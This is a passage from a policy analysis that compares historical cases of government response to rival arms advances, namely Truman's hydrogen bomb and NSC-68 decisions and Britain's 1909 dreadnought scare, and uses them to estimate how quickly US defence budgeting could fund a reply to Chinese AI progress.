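Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb less than five months after the first report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* describes how a special committee of the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission prepared the decision. They disagreed about what to study, but few other people had to consent. The United States did not test a full hydrogen device until November 1952.

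The wider military build-up went differently. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the strategy review, whose members thought the government and the public had been too passive about the Soviet threat. Their report was not what Truman had expected or wanted, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. Instead of approving it at once, he asked what it would cost. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68* suggests the debate might have ended there if North Korea had not invaded the South. The defence budget for fiscal 1951 grew from the $13 billion Truman had proposed to $58 billion.

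So the atomic test was enough to start a weapons programme and a review, but not to get the money for general rearmament. This fits the friction account well, because Truman could order the programme and the review himself, while rearmament needed a large change in the budget, which came in a single jump after months of hesitation. Schweller's theory fits too, because Truman and Nitze's group agreed about the Soviet bomb but disagreed about how much to spend on the response.

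The case has limits as evidence. Some of the extra money paid for the war in Korea, so not all of it was a late response to the Soviet bomb. Nor can anyone know what Truman would have done about NSC-68 if that war had not begun. The war that triggered the spending also had nothing to do with atomic weapons, and a government that waits for such an event leaves the timing of its response to luck.

### Are democracies too slow?

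Schweller thinks democracies are slower to balance against rivals because they have many "veto players", people or institutions that must agree to a policy. His last chapter presents the fascist state as the best example of a state that can mobilise its people, which Stangler finds odd. Jones and colleagues also write that democracies discuss problems more readily than they act on them.

The usual defence of democracy is that argument catches mistakes. A government can respond too strongly as well as too weakly, and Schweller warns that treating a rival with limited aims as a mortal enemy may turn it into one. His case of Paraguay shows what can happen when nobody can object. In the 1860s Paraguay was far more united than Brazil or Argentina, and its leader, Francisco Solano López, could act quickly. He assumed that Argentina was still as divided as a decade earlier and invaded it, which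 pushed his neighbours into an alliance that defeated him. Paraguay was also much smaller than its enemies, so poor judgement was only part of the reason it lost. Stalin also faced no veto players, and he disregarded the warnings of a German invasion in 1941.

Restraint also had some value in the early Cold War. The CIA office that misjudged the Soviet bomb correctly argued that threatening Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Steury credits that unpopular judgement with helping to hold back Western overreaction.

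A second defence is that democracies stick with a policy once they have decided on it. The friction that delays a new policy also protects it afterwards, because opponents have to get a repeal past the same people. Social Security spending, for example, rose by at least 10% a year for three years after the first surge that followed the 1950 law. This argument is weaker for policies that a president orders alone.

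Democracies sometimes delay for reasons that do nothing to improve the decision, such as waiting three months for a place on a committee's timetable. Spending that time checking whether a rival's model is as good as it looks may prevent a serious mistake. Democracies can also move fast, as Britain did in the naval scare of 1909. The number of people who must agree, and whether they already agree on a remedy, probably matters more than whether a country is a democracy.

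### American politics and AI in late 2026

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, with Donald Trump still president. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on. They talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres.

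Those are mostly worries about AI at home, and they don't amount to agreement about China. A voter who wants fewer data centres and a senator who wants to build faster than China may both call AI urgent, but they want nearly opposite things. Leaders also disagree about the remedy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in November that the government be able to block risky training of new models. David Sacks, who advises Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

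In Schweller's terms, the United States has some consensus that AI matters but much less about what to do. The disagreement does not follow party lines neatly, which could make a bargain possible but makes it hard to predict who would vote for a bill. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

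This probably means that, in a response to Chinese progress, measures the president can order alone will come before new funding. Measures that serve several aims should be the easiest to agree on. More money for CAISI's testers, for example, would help both people who worry about Chinese models and people who worry about American ones.

A sudden shock could break the deadlock, as the Korean War did, but unlike that war it might not lead to a buildup. A Chinese model that beat every American one would strengthen those who want to build faster, while a serious accident with an American model would strengthen those who want to slow down, even if China was catching up at the time.

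## The British naval scare of 1909: a fast reply by a democracy

In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin reported that Germany had placed contracts for two battleships at least six months early. Britain's Liberal government had promised to spend less on arms, and some of its most powerful ministers did not believe the warning. Nine months later the government had committed to eight large warships, four times as many as in the previous year. It acted quickly, but its forecast of the German fleet turned out to be badly wrong.

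### What Britain was counting

HMS Dreadnought, which Britain began building in October 1905, was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that the new type was named after it. Counts of dreadnoughts usually included the faster battle cruisers of the Invincible class. The new type threatened Britain's lead because it made older ships matter less. Britain expected to have 40 older first-class battleships in 1912 against Germany's 20, but both countries had started from zero in dreadnoughts only a few years earlier.

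The public judged the navy by the two-power standard. *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, by the historian Seligmann, describes this as a requirement for Britain to have more modern battleships and battle cruisers than the next two naval powers combined. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, preferred a looser test, which compared Britain's total defensive strength with the combined attacking strength of any two other fleets. This let him count older ships, but an MP pointed out in March 1909 that Germany and the United States together had 45 older ships, according to Hansard (1909), the record of parliamentary debates. By then the Conservative leader, Arthur Balfour, was asking only whether Britain would stay ahead of Germany.

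### Evidence that Germany could build faster

For years Britain could safely wait for a rival to start a new ship, because British yards would finish a better one just as soon. From 1905 the Admiralty, the government department that ran the navy, received evidence that this advantage was disappearing. Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy, with only £500 a year for secret work, relied mostly on its attachés in Berlin, who toured German shipyards openly. In October 1906 one of them, Philip Dumas, reported that six German yards could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship in two years if their government told them to hurry.

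A dreadnought's guns and their mountings took longer to make than its hull, and Germany got them mainly from Krupp's works at Essen. The works grew by an average of 5.2 acres a year between 1903 and 1908, and the growth was easy for visitors to see. The Admiralty knew about the expansion in 1905. In August 1907 Dumas saw two new workshops being built solely for German government orders, each with 22,000 square metres of floor.

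The best-known informant was H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, because he later told his story to the newspapers. In May 1906 he warned that Krupp was expanding. His firm made guns and would profit if Britain bought more, and a senior officer noted that "a confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable." When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, remarked that he was only confirming what Dumas had already reported. Slade thought that Germany could soon start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. The Admiralty had estimated in May that Britain's maximum was six a year, each taking two years.

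None of this caused a crisis. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the navy minister), later explained why to Parliament (Hansard, 1909). The Admiralty had known about Krupp's growth in the winter of 1907–08, but a new German navy law required more output anyway, and there was no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of its schedule. This was strategic warning of the usual kind, and Britain ordered no extra ships in response. Its total order for 1908 was only two.

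### Evidence that Germany meant to

Germany set out its building programme in published Fleet Laws, so a departure from it was easy to recognise. In late July 1908 the American attaché in Berlin reported that Germany was considering starting a battleship that was not in its budget. Dumas, who was just leaving Berlin, seems to have told London much the same in person in early August. He later wrote that he had also explained the reason, which was that the yards were short of work and did not want to dismiss their men.

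A letter from the time supports this claim, which was made afterwards and would be weak evidence on its own. On 14 August Admiral John Fisher, the First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head), wrote to McKenna about a report of an extra German dreadnought, meant "to take advantage of slackness of work in German dockyards". He added, "By November we ought to know the truth of this."

On 13 October the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that Germany had already assigned orders for two battleships of its 1909 programme. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story, and on 21 October he wrote that there seemed to be "no doubt" about the contracts. In mid-November he added that the builders were collecting material. This was much better evidence than the summer's rumour, so 21 October is the fairest date to measure the government's response from.

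The Admiralty then sought confirmation from Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran the gun and shipbuilding business of the arms company Vickers. He travelled to Germany in late February 1909. A yard in Hamburg let him into its commercial section. From there he could see that it had started no unexpected warships, though its plating shop looked busier than its known orders justified. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship, whose contract was not due until April.

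Dawson also passed on figures for nickel, which manufacturers needed for armour and heavy guns. In June 1909 he reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons for the second half of the year, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a whole year. That pointed to a large output of arms but could not show when any particular ship would be ready.

### From the report to the orders

Asquith had made McKenna First Lord in 1908 largely because he expected him to resist the admirals' requests for money. McKenna had been strict about spending at the Treasury, so his support for more ships carried weight. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill, another Cabinet minister, thought four ships were enough.

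On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, signed a statement affirming that the German acceleration was real, and let it be known that they would all resign if the government ignored them. Four days later one of them, Alfred Winsloe, explained their reasoning in a private letter. He expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912, and possibly 21 if it placed orders early again the next year. Fisher fought first for six new British ships and then for eight, and McKenna also came to support eight.

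The Cabinet agreed to four ships immediately and four more "if needed", a formula that Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024) call face-saving in *Surpassing the German Challenge*. The navy estimates, the government's annual request to Parliament for naval spending, provided money for the first four. In them, the government also gave notice that it would seek power to order parts for the other four, with construction to start on 1 April 1910, the first day of a new financial year.

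McKenna defended this plan in the House of Commons on 16 March. He said Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912, while Britain would have 16, or 20 with the conditional ships (Hansard, 1909). Balfour replied that Germany might have 21 or even 25 and called the programme "utterly insufficient". Outside Parliament, people who agreed with him took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait."

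The government confirmed the second four ships on 26 July. By then its reasons had changed somewhat. In Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* (1909), McKenna cited new Italian and Austrian programmes of four dreadnoughts each, and described only one German ship, from the 1909 programme, as started early.

| Date | Days after Heath's report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 1908 | 0 | Heath reports the early contracts |
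| 15 January 1909 | 86 | The Sea Lords sign their statement |
| 16 March 1909 | 146 | McKenna presents the estimates |
| 8 July 1909 | 260 | Work starts on the first of the four certain ships |
| 26 July 1909 | 278 | The government commits itself to the other four |
| Early December 1909 | About 410 | The Admiralty starts placing firm orders for them |
| 31 March 1912 | 1,257 | Deadline for completing all eight |

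Counting from Dumas's conversation with Fisher on 4 August 1908 would add 78 days to each figure. By that count, the government still presented a larger programme in under eight months and decided on all eight ships in just under a year.

Arthur Lee, who spoke for the opposition on the navy, complained of "inexcusable inaction" since March and argued that builders could start the second four by November if the Admiralty ordered them at once. The Admiralty placed a conditional order for gun mountings in August (Hansard, 1909) but otherwise waited until December.

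The Admiralty allowed nearly 28 months from the first order to a finished ship, according to Hansard (1910). By that estimate, ships due at the end of March 1912 had to be ordered by about the end of November 1909, and the Admiralty ordered them just before then. Lee pointed out that Britain's last six dreadnoughts had taken an average of 26½ months to finish after their keels were laid. At that pace, ships begun in April 1910 would be ready in mid-June 1912, more than two months late.

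Waiting from March to July gave ministers four more months of evidence before they had to decide. The further delay until December probably did more to move spending into the next financial year.

### Seventeen expected, ten built

| Source of forecast | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|
| German government | 13 at the end of 1912 |
| McKenna | Possibly 17 by April 1912 |
| Winsloe | 17, possibly 21, by April 1912 |
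| Balfour | 17, 21 or 25 by April 1912, depending on new orders |
| Actual number | 10 by spring 1912 |

At the end of March 1909, the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, admitted that he had promised two contracts early. He said he did this to get a better price, and that the builders would get no money until the German parliament approved it. He still expected delivery 36 months after 1 April 1909. He added that if a yard began early to keep its workers, that was the yard's own decision. Papers Past's *Germany and Fast Building* reports that the German government had already assured London that the early contracts would not affect the speed of building.

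British intelligence was right about the contracts, but the Admiralty was wrong to infer that Germany would finish the two ships early. Neither the battleship Oldenburg nor the battle cruiser Goeben entered service ahead of schedule. Seligmann finds that German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build large ships. One combine made nearly all the German navy's armour and often delivered it late, and the navy had no other supplier it could use to put pressure on the combine. The navy's own procurement system also caused delays through hurried design changes, avoidable mistakes and late inspections.

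The German figures were not entirely reliable either. In August 1911, Papers Past's *The German Navy* reported that three sister battleships had taken 31½ to 33½ months to build, a little less than Berlin had claimed but much longer than the two years Balfour had assumed for both countries. German law provided for four new ships a year at the time, so assuming that each would be ready a year early added about four ships to the forecast, more than half of the seven-ship error.

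Germany had ten dreadnoughts in spring 1912, so Britain's original plan for 16 would have left it comfortably ahead. Britain therefore did not need the second four ships to meet the danger McKenna had described in March 1909, though they were also a response to Italy and Austria. Germany did reach 21, but only after the First World War had begun.

### Gossip, a manufactured panic or honest caution?

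Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". He had some reason to be suspicious, because Mulliner and Dawson both worked for arms companies. Seligmann thinks the Admiralty trusted Dawson more because of his naval background, but his employer, Vickers, also stood to gain from a bigger programme. The best answer to Lloyd George is that Heath had reported the contracts four months before Dawson's trip, and Tirpitz later confirmed them.

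Some historians have suggested that the Admiralty used the German threat to get more money. Seligmann replies with private letters and internal papers, in which officials had no need to frighten the public. Winsloe gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a letter to a fellow officer, and Slade wrote in his diary that Germany intended to start eight ships by the end of 1909. In January 1913, long after the scare, an internal Admiralty document still stated that Germany had allotted the two contracts in autumn 1908. McKenna also risked his career by reversing his position.

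This is strong evidence that the Admiralty believed in the early contracts. Winsloe's letter is better evidence that it believed Germany would have 17 ships, which the 1913 document does not show. The Admiralty could also have been both sincere and self-interested. The junior Sea Lords had pressed for more spending in December 1907, before anyone had heard of early contracts, so they had reason to welcome news that supported their case.

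Honest caution is probably the best explanation. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and once the Admiralty caught him doing so, it stopped trusting his assurances about when they would be finished. Fisher wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying!" But the Admiralty was also careless. It had identified guns and mountings as the bottleneck in German shipbuilding, and when Krupp's new workshops removed it, officials seem to have assumed that no other remained. Their surviving papers show little awareness of the trouble with armour or procurement. Officials also gave too little weight to the harmless explanation in Fisher's letter of August 1908, that the German yards were short of work.

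In March 1912 an MP asked Churchill, by then First Lord, about McKenna's claim that Germany could build dreadnoughts almost as fast as Britain. Churchill replied that McKenna had meant the potential rate, not the actual one, and called this "a very important distinction" (Hansard, 1912). The distinction had been easy to miss in the 1909 debates.

### Why the reply was quick

Both sides in the argument used the same measure, the number of ships. A minister could see that 17 German ships against 16 British ones would be a problem without understanding naval tactics. The German Fleet Laws supplied a baseline, so the dispute was about a few ships and dates. This made a decision easier to reach, but it also made weak forecasts look exact.

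Britain also knew how to build dreadnoughts, so it could order more without waiting for research to succeed, and it could estimate their building time to within a few months. It had spare capacity too. The two large ships it ordered in 1908 were a third of the Admiralty's estimated maximum of six a year, and in spring 1909 it expected eight firms to compete for contracts for two ships. The Admiralty gave one of the later contracts to a Thames yard that had been practically closed for years. Starting all eight ships in one year would have exceeded the estimated maximum, which was also a practical reason to build them in two groups.

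Heath's report arrived in October, and the government had to present its navy estimates in March, so ministers could not put off the argument for long. They also did not need all the money in advance. The Commons approved the second four ships in July 1909, the Admiralty ordered them in December and January, and it was March 1910 before McKenna asked for the £457,000 that had fallen due on them. If the Admiralty had needed the money before placing the orders, it would have missed its own deadline.

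The opposition wanted more ships than the government did, so Asquith could lose some votes on his own side and still pass the programme, and he would have faced a stronger attack for doing too little. McKenna was also unusually credible, because ministers expected admirals to ask for battleships but had appointed him to save money. Schweller's idea of elite consensus does not fit this case well, since the Cabinet was bitterly divided. The conditional formula let ministers act before they agreed, because Lloyd George's side could say it had accepted only four ships.

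### How Britain paid

The navy estimates rose by about a quarter in two years, from £32.3 million in 1908–09 to £35.1 million in 1909–10 and then to £40.6 million, according to Hansard (1910). McKenna preferred to pay for naval works out of annual revenue instead of loans, because he thought the navy was more careful when it had to ask Parliament for every penny.

Most of the political difficulty was over taxes. The naval increase was one of the causes of Lloyd George's "People's Budget" of 1909, which also had to pay for old-age pensions. The budget raised taxes on high incomes and inheritances and introduced new ones on land. The opposition wanted the ships, but Lee said that this did not oblige it to support "wild cat schemes for raising the money". The House of Lords rejected the budget at the end of November 1909, days before the Admiralty began ordering the second four ships, and passed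 it only after a general election. If the orders had depended on the budget, the quarrel might have delayed the ships by months.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Governments can inspect a rival's AI more closely than Dawson could inspect a battleship from the ice, at least once a company has released a model. But AI has no agreed unit to count, as the dreadnought was, which is partly why estimates of China's lag vary so much. Chinese companies also don't follow anything like the German Fleet Laws, from which Britain knew years ahead how many ships to expect.

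Estimates of what a rival could build from its chips and data centres carry the same risk as Slade's estimates from shipyards and gun factories. They may be too high because they miss a bottleneck, such as electricity or skilled staff. They can also be too low if the rival finds a way to manage with less.

A government can order known products such as chips, data centres or more testers, but it can't order a model with a specified ability by a set date, as the Admiralty could order a ship. It also can't count on idle capacity like that of the British shipyards. The politics are less favourable too, because the main pressure on the government in 1909 was to build more, while American voters and politicians in late 2026 were pressing for different things.

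The greatest difference is speed. Britain could take nine months to decide because a battleship took two or three years to build, and its new ships could still be ready by the time the danger was expected. The highest recent estimate of the American lead over China in AI is also nine months, so a decision as slow as Britain's could use up the whole lead before anyone had placed an order.

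## How defence budget cycles delay a reply

In December 1909 the British Admiralty began ordering battleships about three months before it asked Parliament for the money then due on them. The Pentagon generally can't do that, because federal law bars officials from signing a contract before Congress has appropriated the money. Congress normally does so once a year, for a budget the Pentagon began preparing about two years earlier.

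### Who decides what, and when

The Pentagon builds its budget through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE). Robert McNamara introduced the first version in 1961, as secretary of defense, to connect spending with strategy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the process follows the calendar, and that work on any fiscal year typically begins more than two years before the spending. An American fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the year it ends in, so fiscal 2028 begins in October 2027.

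| Phase | Who leads | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The under secretary for policy, with a large role for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Guidance on threats and priorities |
| Programming | Each service writes a plan, and the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation reviews it | A five-year spending plan |
| Budgeting | The comptroller, who is the chief financial officer | A detailed budget for the first of the five years |
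| Execution | The services spend the money, and the secretary's staff check the results | Reviews of spending and performance |

A warning about a rival's AI can affect the guidance fairly easily, since the guidance is partly a list of threats. Programming is harder to change because each service has a limited budget, so money for a new AI programme has to come from ships, aircraft or something else that already has supporters.

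The finished budget usually goes to the White House's Office of Management and Budget in December. The president must send the full request to Congress by the first Monday in February, which leaves Congress about eight months to pass it before the fiscal year begins. Presidents sometimes miss this deadline, especially in their first year. The administration released the fiscal 2026 defence request in stages between 2 May and 26 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

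### A warning in January 2027

Suppose the government receives a credible warning in January 2027, believes it and decides that month on a reply that needs a new military programme. The Pentagon has already sent the White House its part of the fiscal 2028 request, which is weeks from publication, so the programme has to wait for the fiscal 2029 request.

| Date | Step | Months after the warning |
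|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The warning arrives | 0 |
| 1 February 2027 | The fiscal 2028 request is due, too soon to include the reply | 1 |
| Spring and summer 2027 | The services write plans that begin with fiscal 2029 | 3 to 8 |
| December 2027 | The Pentagon sends its fiscal 2029 budget to the White House | 11 |
| 7 February 2028 | The fiscal 2029 request is due in Congress | 13 |
| 1 October 2028 | Fiscal 2029 begins, and money is available at the earliest | 21 |
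| Early February 2029 | Money is available if Congress is as late as it was for fiscal 2026 | 25 |

The wait can be longer than 21 months, because it depends on when in the year the warning comes. If early December is the last chance to add something to a budget request, money arrives about ten months after a warning that just meets the deadline and 22 months after one that just misses it, with an average of 16. But a large programme usually needs a place in the services' own plans, which they finish around the summer. With an August cutoff, the wait ranges from 14 to 26 months and averages 20.

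All these figures assume that leaders accept the warning and choose a reply immediately. They also leave out the time the Pentagon needs to sign contracts and the contractors need to deliver after the money becomes available.

### What a continuing resolution adds

Congress rarely passes the defence budget on time. When it misses the deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps spending at about last year's level. The Pentagon has worked under one in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to *Defense Budget* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

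The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) counts 32 continuing resolutions from fiscal 2015 to 2024, covering 1,136 days. They averaged 114 days a year, including fiscal 2019, when Congress was on time.

| Fiscal year | Days from 1 October to full-year funding |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2024, average | About 114 |
| 2017, the longest in that decade | 216 |
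| 2025 | No regular defence bill; a continuing resolution covered the whole year |
| 2026 | 125, including two shutdowns |
| 2027 | At least 71 |

For fiscal 2027, Congress passed a continuing resolution unusually early, on 1 September 2026, but it lasts only until 11 December. When it passed, none of the year's 12 spending bills had left the Senate Appropriations Committee, as Marcia Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. By the end of November, a second continuing resolution seemed most likely. The White House had reportedly suggested 31 March as its end date, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, while some Democrats preferred February. The March date would make the delay 181 days.

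Fiscal 2029, the year in the worked example, could easily be worse than average. It begins five weeks before a presidential election, and a new president will take office the following January. The 216-day delay came in fiscal 2017 and the full-year continuing resolution in fiscal 2025, and both years also began just before a change of president. Fiscal 2021 did too, but Congress finished by the end of December. A 216-day delay would put the first money for the reply in May 2029, 28 months after the warning.

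A continuing resolution especially hinders a reply to something new, because it generally bars "new starts", meaning projects that had no money the year before. It also bars increases in production and usually in funding. In fiscal 2024, for instance, the military had planned to buy ten space launches but could buy only three, the same number as the year before. A project to combine data from space sensors had $58 million instead of its budgeted $205 million. Existing work continues, though. When the government shut down in October 2025, the Pentagon lacked permission to start new work more than it lacked money, since it still had $382.4 billion from earlier laws that it had not committed to contracts.

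Congress can write exceptions, called anomalies, into a continuing resolution. For the first resolution of fiscal 2024, the military services asked the comptroller for 87 acquisition anomalies. The Pentagon forwarded 46 to the White House, and Congress approved one. But the fiscal 2027 law included a number of the exceptions the White House wanted. The full-year law for fiscal 2025 also allowed some new starts, according to Goss in *DOD's First Year-Long CR*.

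The harm these laws do is harder to establish. GAO surveyed 74 acquisition programmes, and 36 reported effects on their schedules, such as late contracts or deliveries. But those reports came from programme officials, who have an obvious reason to blame Congress for delays, and the inspector general found that the Pentagon does not track the effects. The department also makes the problem worse. Its midyear review judges programmes' spending against the money they expected, and under the 2024 guidance a continuing resolution did not excuse slow spending, so a programme that got its money late can look as though it didn't need it.

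### Moving money that Congress has already approved

The quickest legal source of money for a reply is usually another programme. Shifting funds within one appropriations account is a reprogramming, and shifting them between accounts is a transfer, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) defines the terms. For fiscal 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* explains the limit on what the Pentagon can move into or out of a weapons or research budget line without asking first:

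limit = the smaller of $15 million and 20% of the line

A research line of $30 million can therefore gain or lose only $6 million. For any line above $75 million, the limit is $15 million. These limits apply to the year's total, so the Pentagon can't avoid them by making several small moves.

The defence committees must approve in advance any move above the limit, as well as smaller ones that use the general transfer authority, start something new or touch an item in which Congress has taken a special interest. In a fiscal 2026 request to move about $40 million within Army accounts, the DOD Comptroller had to state that the money was for higher priorities arising from "unforeseen military requirements". A rival's unexpected AI model could probably meet that test, but one that intelligence agencies had predicted for years might be harder to describe as unforeseen.

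This route can pay for a new programme mid-year. In another fiscal 2026 action, the DOD Comptroller moved $111.5 million for a classified Air Force research programme listed in the notice as a new start. But the annual ceiling on transfers is small. In fiscal 2021 it was $4 billion, roughly half of one per cent of the defence budget. The Pentagon also had to submit its multiple-programme requests for fiscal 2026 by 30 June, so a warning in July or August would have missed that deadline.

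Alternatively, the Pentagon can ask Congress to change a budget it is already considering. In the example, the committees will be working on the fiscal 2028 bill throughout 2027. If they add money for the reply, it could arrive in October 2027, nine months after the warning instead of 21. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, described a similar plan for fiscal 2027 in Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). Under that plan, the department would have to cut other spending or postpone it until fiscal 2028.

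### New money outside the annual bill

Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation at any time, and it approved $40 billion three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the request that the White House sent in June 2026 stalled. The request was for $87.6 billion, mostly for defence and the war with Iran, and included almost $12 billion for technologies such as drones, satellite networks and advanced computing. By late August Congress had not passed it, and *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considered passage unlikely. Democrats objected to the unpopular war, so the technology money was held up by a dispute that had little to do with technology.

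Reconciliation lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, though both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution. In July 2025 Republicans used it to give defence $156.2 billion, which the Pentagon can commit until September 2029. That long deadline should suit an uncertain threat, but the money was slow to reach programmes. The Pentagon reportedly did not send Congress a plan for distributing the last of it until 23 February 2026, 234 days after the president signed the law.

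The administration then took a bigger risk, asking for $350 billion of its fiscal 2027 defence budget through reconciliation. About $103 billion of that was for new technology, including AI and autonomous weapons. By late August the budget resolutions in both chambers allowed only $60 billion for defence in total. Programmes that depend on such one-time money are also at risk under a continuing resolution, which carries forward only what Congress funded through ordinary appropriations. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee tried to make up part of the shortfall. Its bill, summarised in the committee's *Defense, 2027*, moved nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular budget, but that money then had to wait for the continuing resolution to end.

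From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers, so the president's party will no longer be able to pass a reconciliation bill on its own. If a warning came that month, almost any way of providing new money for a reply would need support from both parties.

Emergency powers mostly change which customers suppliers serve first. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put military orders ahead of commercial ones, and a priority rating can take effect within weeks. The president could use this power to get AI chips to the Pentagon sooner, but the Pentagon would still need money from Congress to pay for them. The act also allows spending to expand industrial capacity, but Congress has to fund that too.

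### Sputnik, armoured trucks and Replicator

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Four months later, on 7 February 1958, the Pentagon founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), and Congress passed a supplemental defence appropriation the same month. Congress and the administration agreed that the country had to respond, and ARPA could begin with projects that the services were already running. The Army had already launched the first American satellite on 31 January, 84 days after getting permission to prepare, using a type of rocket it had first flown in 1956.

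The mine-resistant trucks that the United States sent to Iraq are often cited as an example of how fast the Pentagon can buy. Roadside bombs were killing soldiers in ordinary vehicles, and the new trucks had V-shaped hulls that deflected blasts from below. In May 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made them the department's top purchasing priority. In June he gave them the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act, and in July the Pentagon asked Congress to let it shift about $1.2 billion to buy more. At the end of September Congress provided another $5.2 billion for them in a continuing resolution, a kind of law that normally stops new spending. About 1,500 of the trucks were in Iraq by the end of the year.

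But Marines in Iraq had asked for 1,169 such vehicles in February 2005. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that the Marine command handling the request had not sought money for it or taken it to the board that could have approved it. The first large deliveries came almost three years after the request. More than two of those years passed before Gates made his decision, and the deliveries took another eight months. The budget calendar was not the main obstacle here, because faster funding would not have helped while nobody was trying to fund the request.

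Replicator was much closer to a response to a rival's technology. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The department assembled about $500 million for fiscal 2024, partly by reprogramming existing funds and partly from the regular defence bill. Congress did not pass that bill until March 2024, almost seven months after the announcement. The first drones arrived in May, nine months after the announcement, which was quick by Pentagon standards.

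Press reports put the number delivered by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds. Production and technical problems seem to have mattered as well as money. The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and requested $53.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, mostly through a reconciliation bill whose passage was uncertain. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who works on the effort, warned in September 2026 that it would lose momentum if it did not "get something".

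In all three cases the early results came from designs that already existed. The Army had a rocket, manufacturers were already building mine-resistant trucks, and one of the first Replicator drones was already in production. Quick funding works best when there is something ready to buy. If a reply to a rival's AI needs research first, getting the money in four months instead of 21 would help, but the government would still have to wait for the research.

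### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

After two years of work and more than 400 interviews, the bipartisan Commission on PPBE Reform published its *Final Report* (2024). Its first recommendation was to replace PPBE with a Defense Resourcing System that would merge parts of programming and budgeting and require fewer documents. The commission also proposed letting programmes start under a continuing resolution if the president had requested them and both the House and Senate had approved the funding. The Pentagon partly endorsed that proposal in August 2024 and published a plan for the recommendations it had accepted in January 2025.

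Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced a broader overhaul of weapons buying in late 2025, and Congress put some of it into law that December. The Pentagon began dismantling its old system for approving military requirements, and Hegseth told the joint board that ran it to stop reviewing the services' individual requests as far as the law allowed. These changes could save time before a programme enters the budget.

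Proposals to change the budget itself made little progress. The Army wanted the reprogramming limit raised from $15 million to $50 million for procurement and $25 million for research, according to Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026). Appropriators refused and discouraged the Pentagon from asking again. They also declined to merge the separate categories of money for research, procurement and operations, which poorly suit software that developers keep changing after release. They did approve all 13 of the budget line consolidations the Army had proposed.

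The reforms may shorten the time between choosing a weapon and signing a contract, but a new programme still has to wait for the February budget request and the start of the fiscal year in October. Cuts to the Pentagon's acquisition staff could lengthen the later steps. Appropriators pointed out that contracting officers and financial managers are essential to the faster methods Hegseth wants.

### Why Congress wants to keep control

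The US Constitution allows the government to spend only what Congress has appropriated. An annual vote gives members regular leverage over a department that might otherwise tell them little, and limits on moving money stop officials from spending it on something Congress has rejected. Members have recent reason to worry about this, because in 2019 the Trump administration shifted $2.5 billion of Pentagon money to barriers on the Mexican border over the objections of congressional committees.

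Appropriators also argue that speed is not enough. In the statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 law, they wrote that "rapid delivery of ineffective weapon systems at exorbitant cost" would not help the armed forces. They blame the Pentagon for some of its own delays, because much of the time their staff spend on large reprogramming requests goes to waiting for missing details. The Golden Dome missile shield supports their case for oversight. Congress gave it about $23 billion through the 2025 reconciliation law, and the Pentagon then failed to provide a complete budget, a schedule or a final design. AI spending carries the same risk, because a frightening report about a rival makes it easy to request a lot of money with a thin plan.

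That is a good argument for voting on new programmes and requiring the Pentagon to explain large transfers, but a poor one for continuing resolutions, which also delay programmes that Congress supports. The commission's proposal on new starts would preserve Congress's control and remove some of that delay. But it can work only if Congress has agreed on the programme, so it would not have helped on 1 October 2026, when the Senate committee had not yet produced a defence bill.

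### Most AI money does not wait for October

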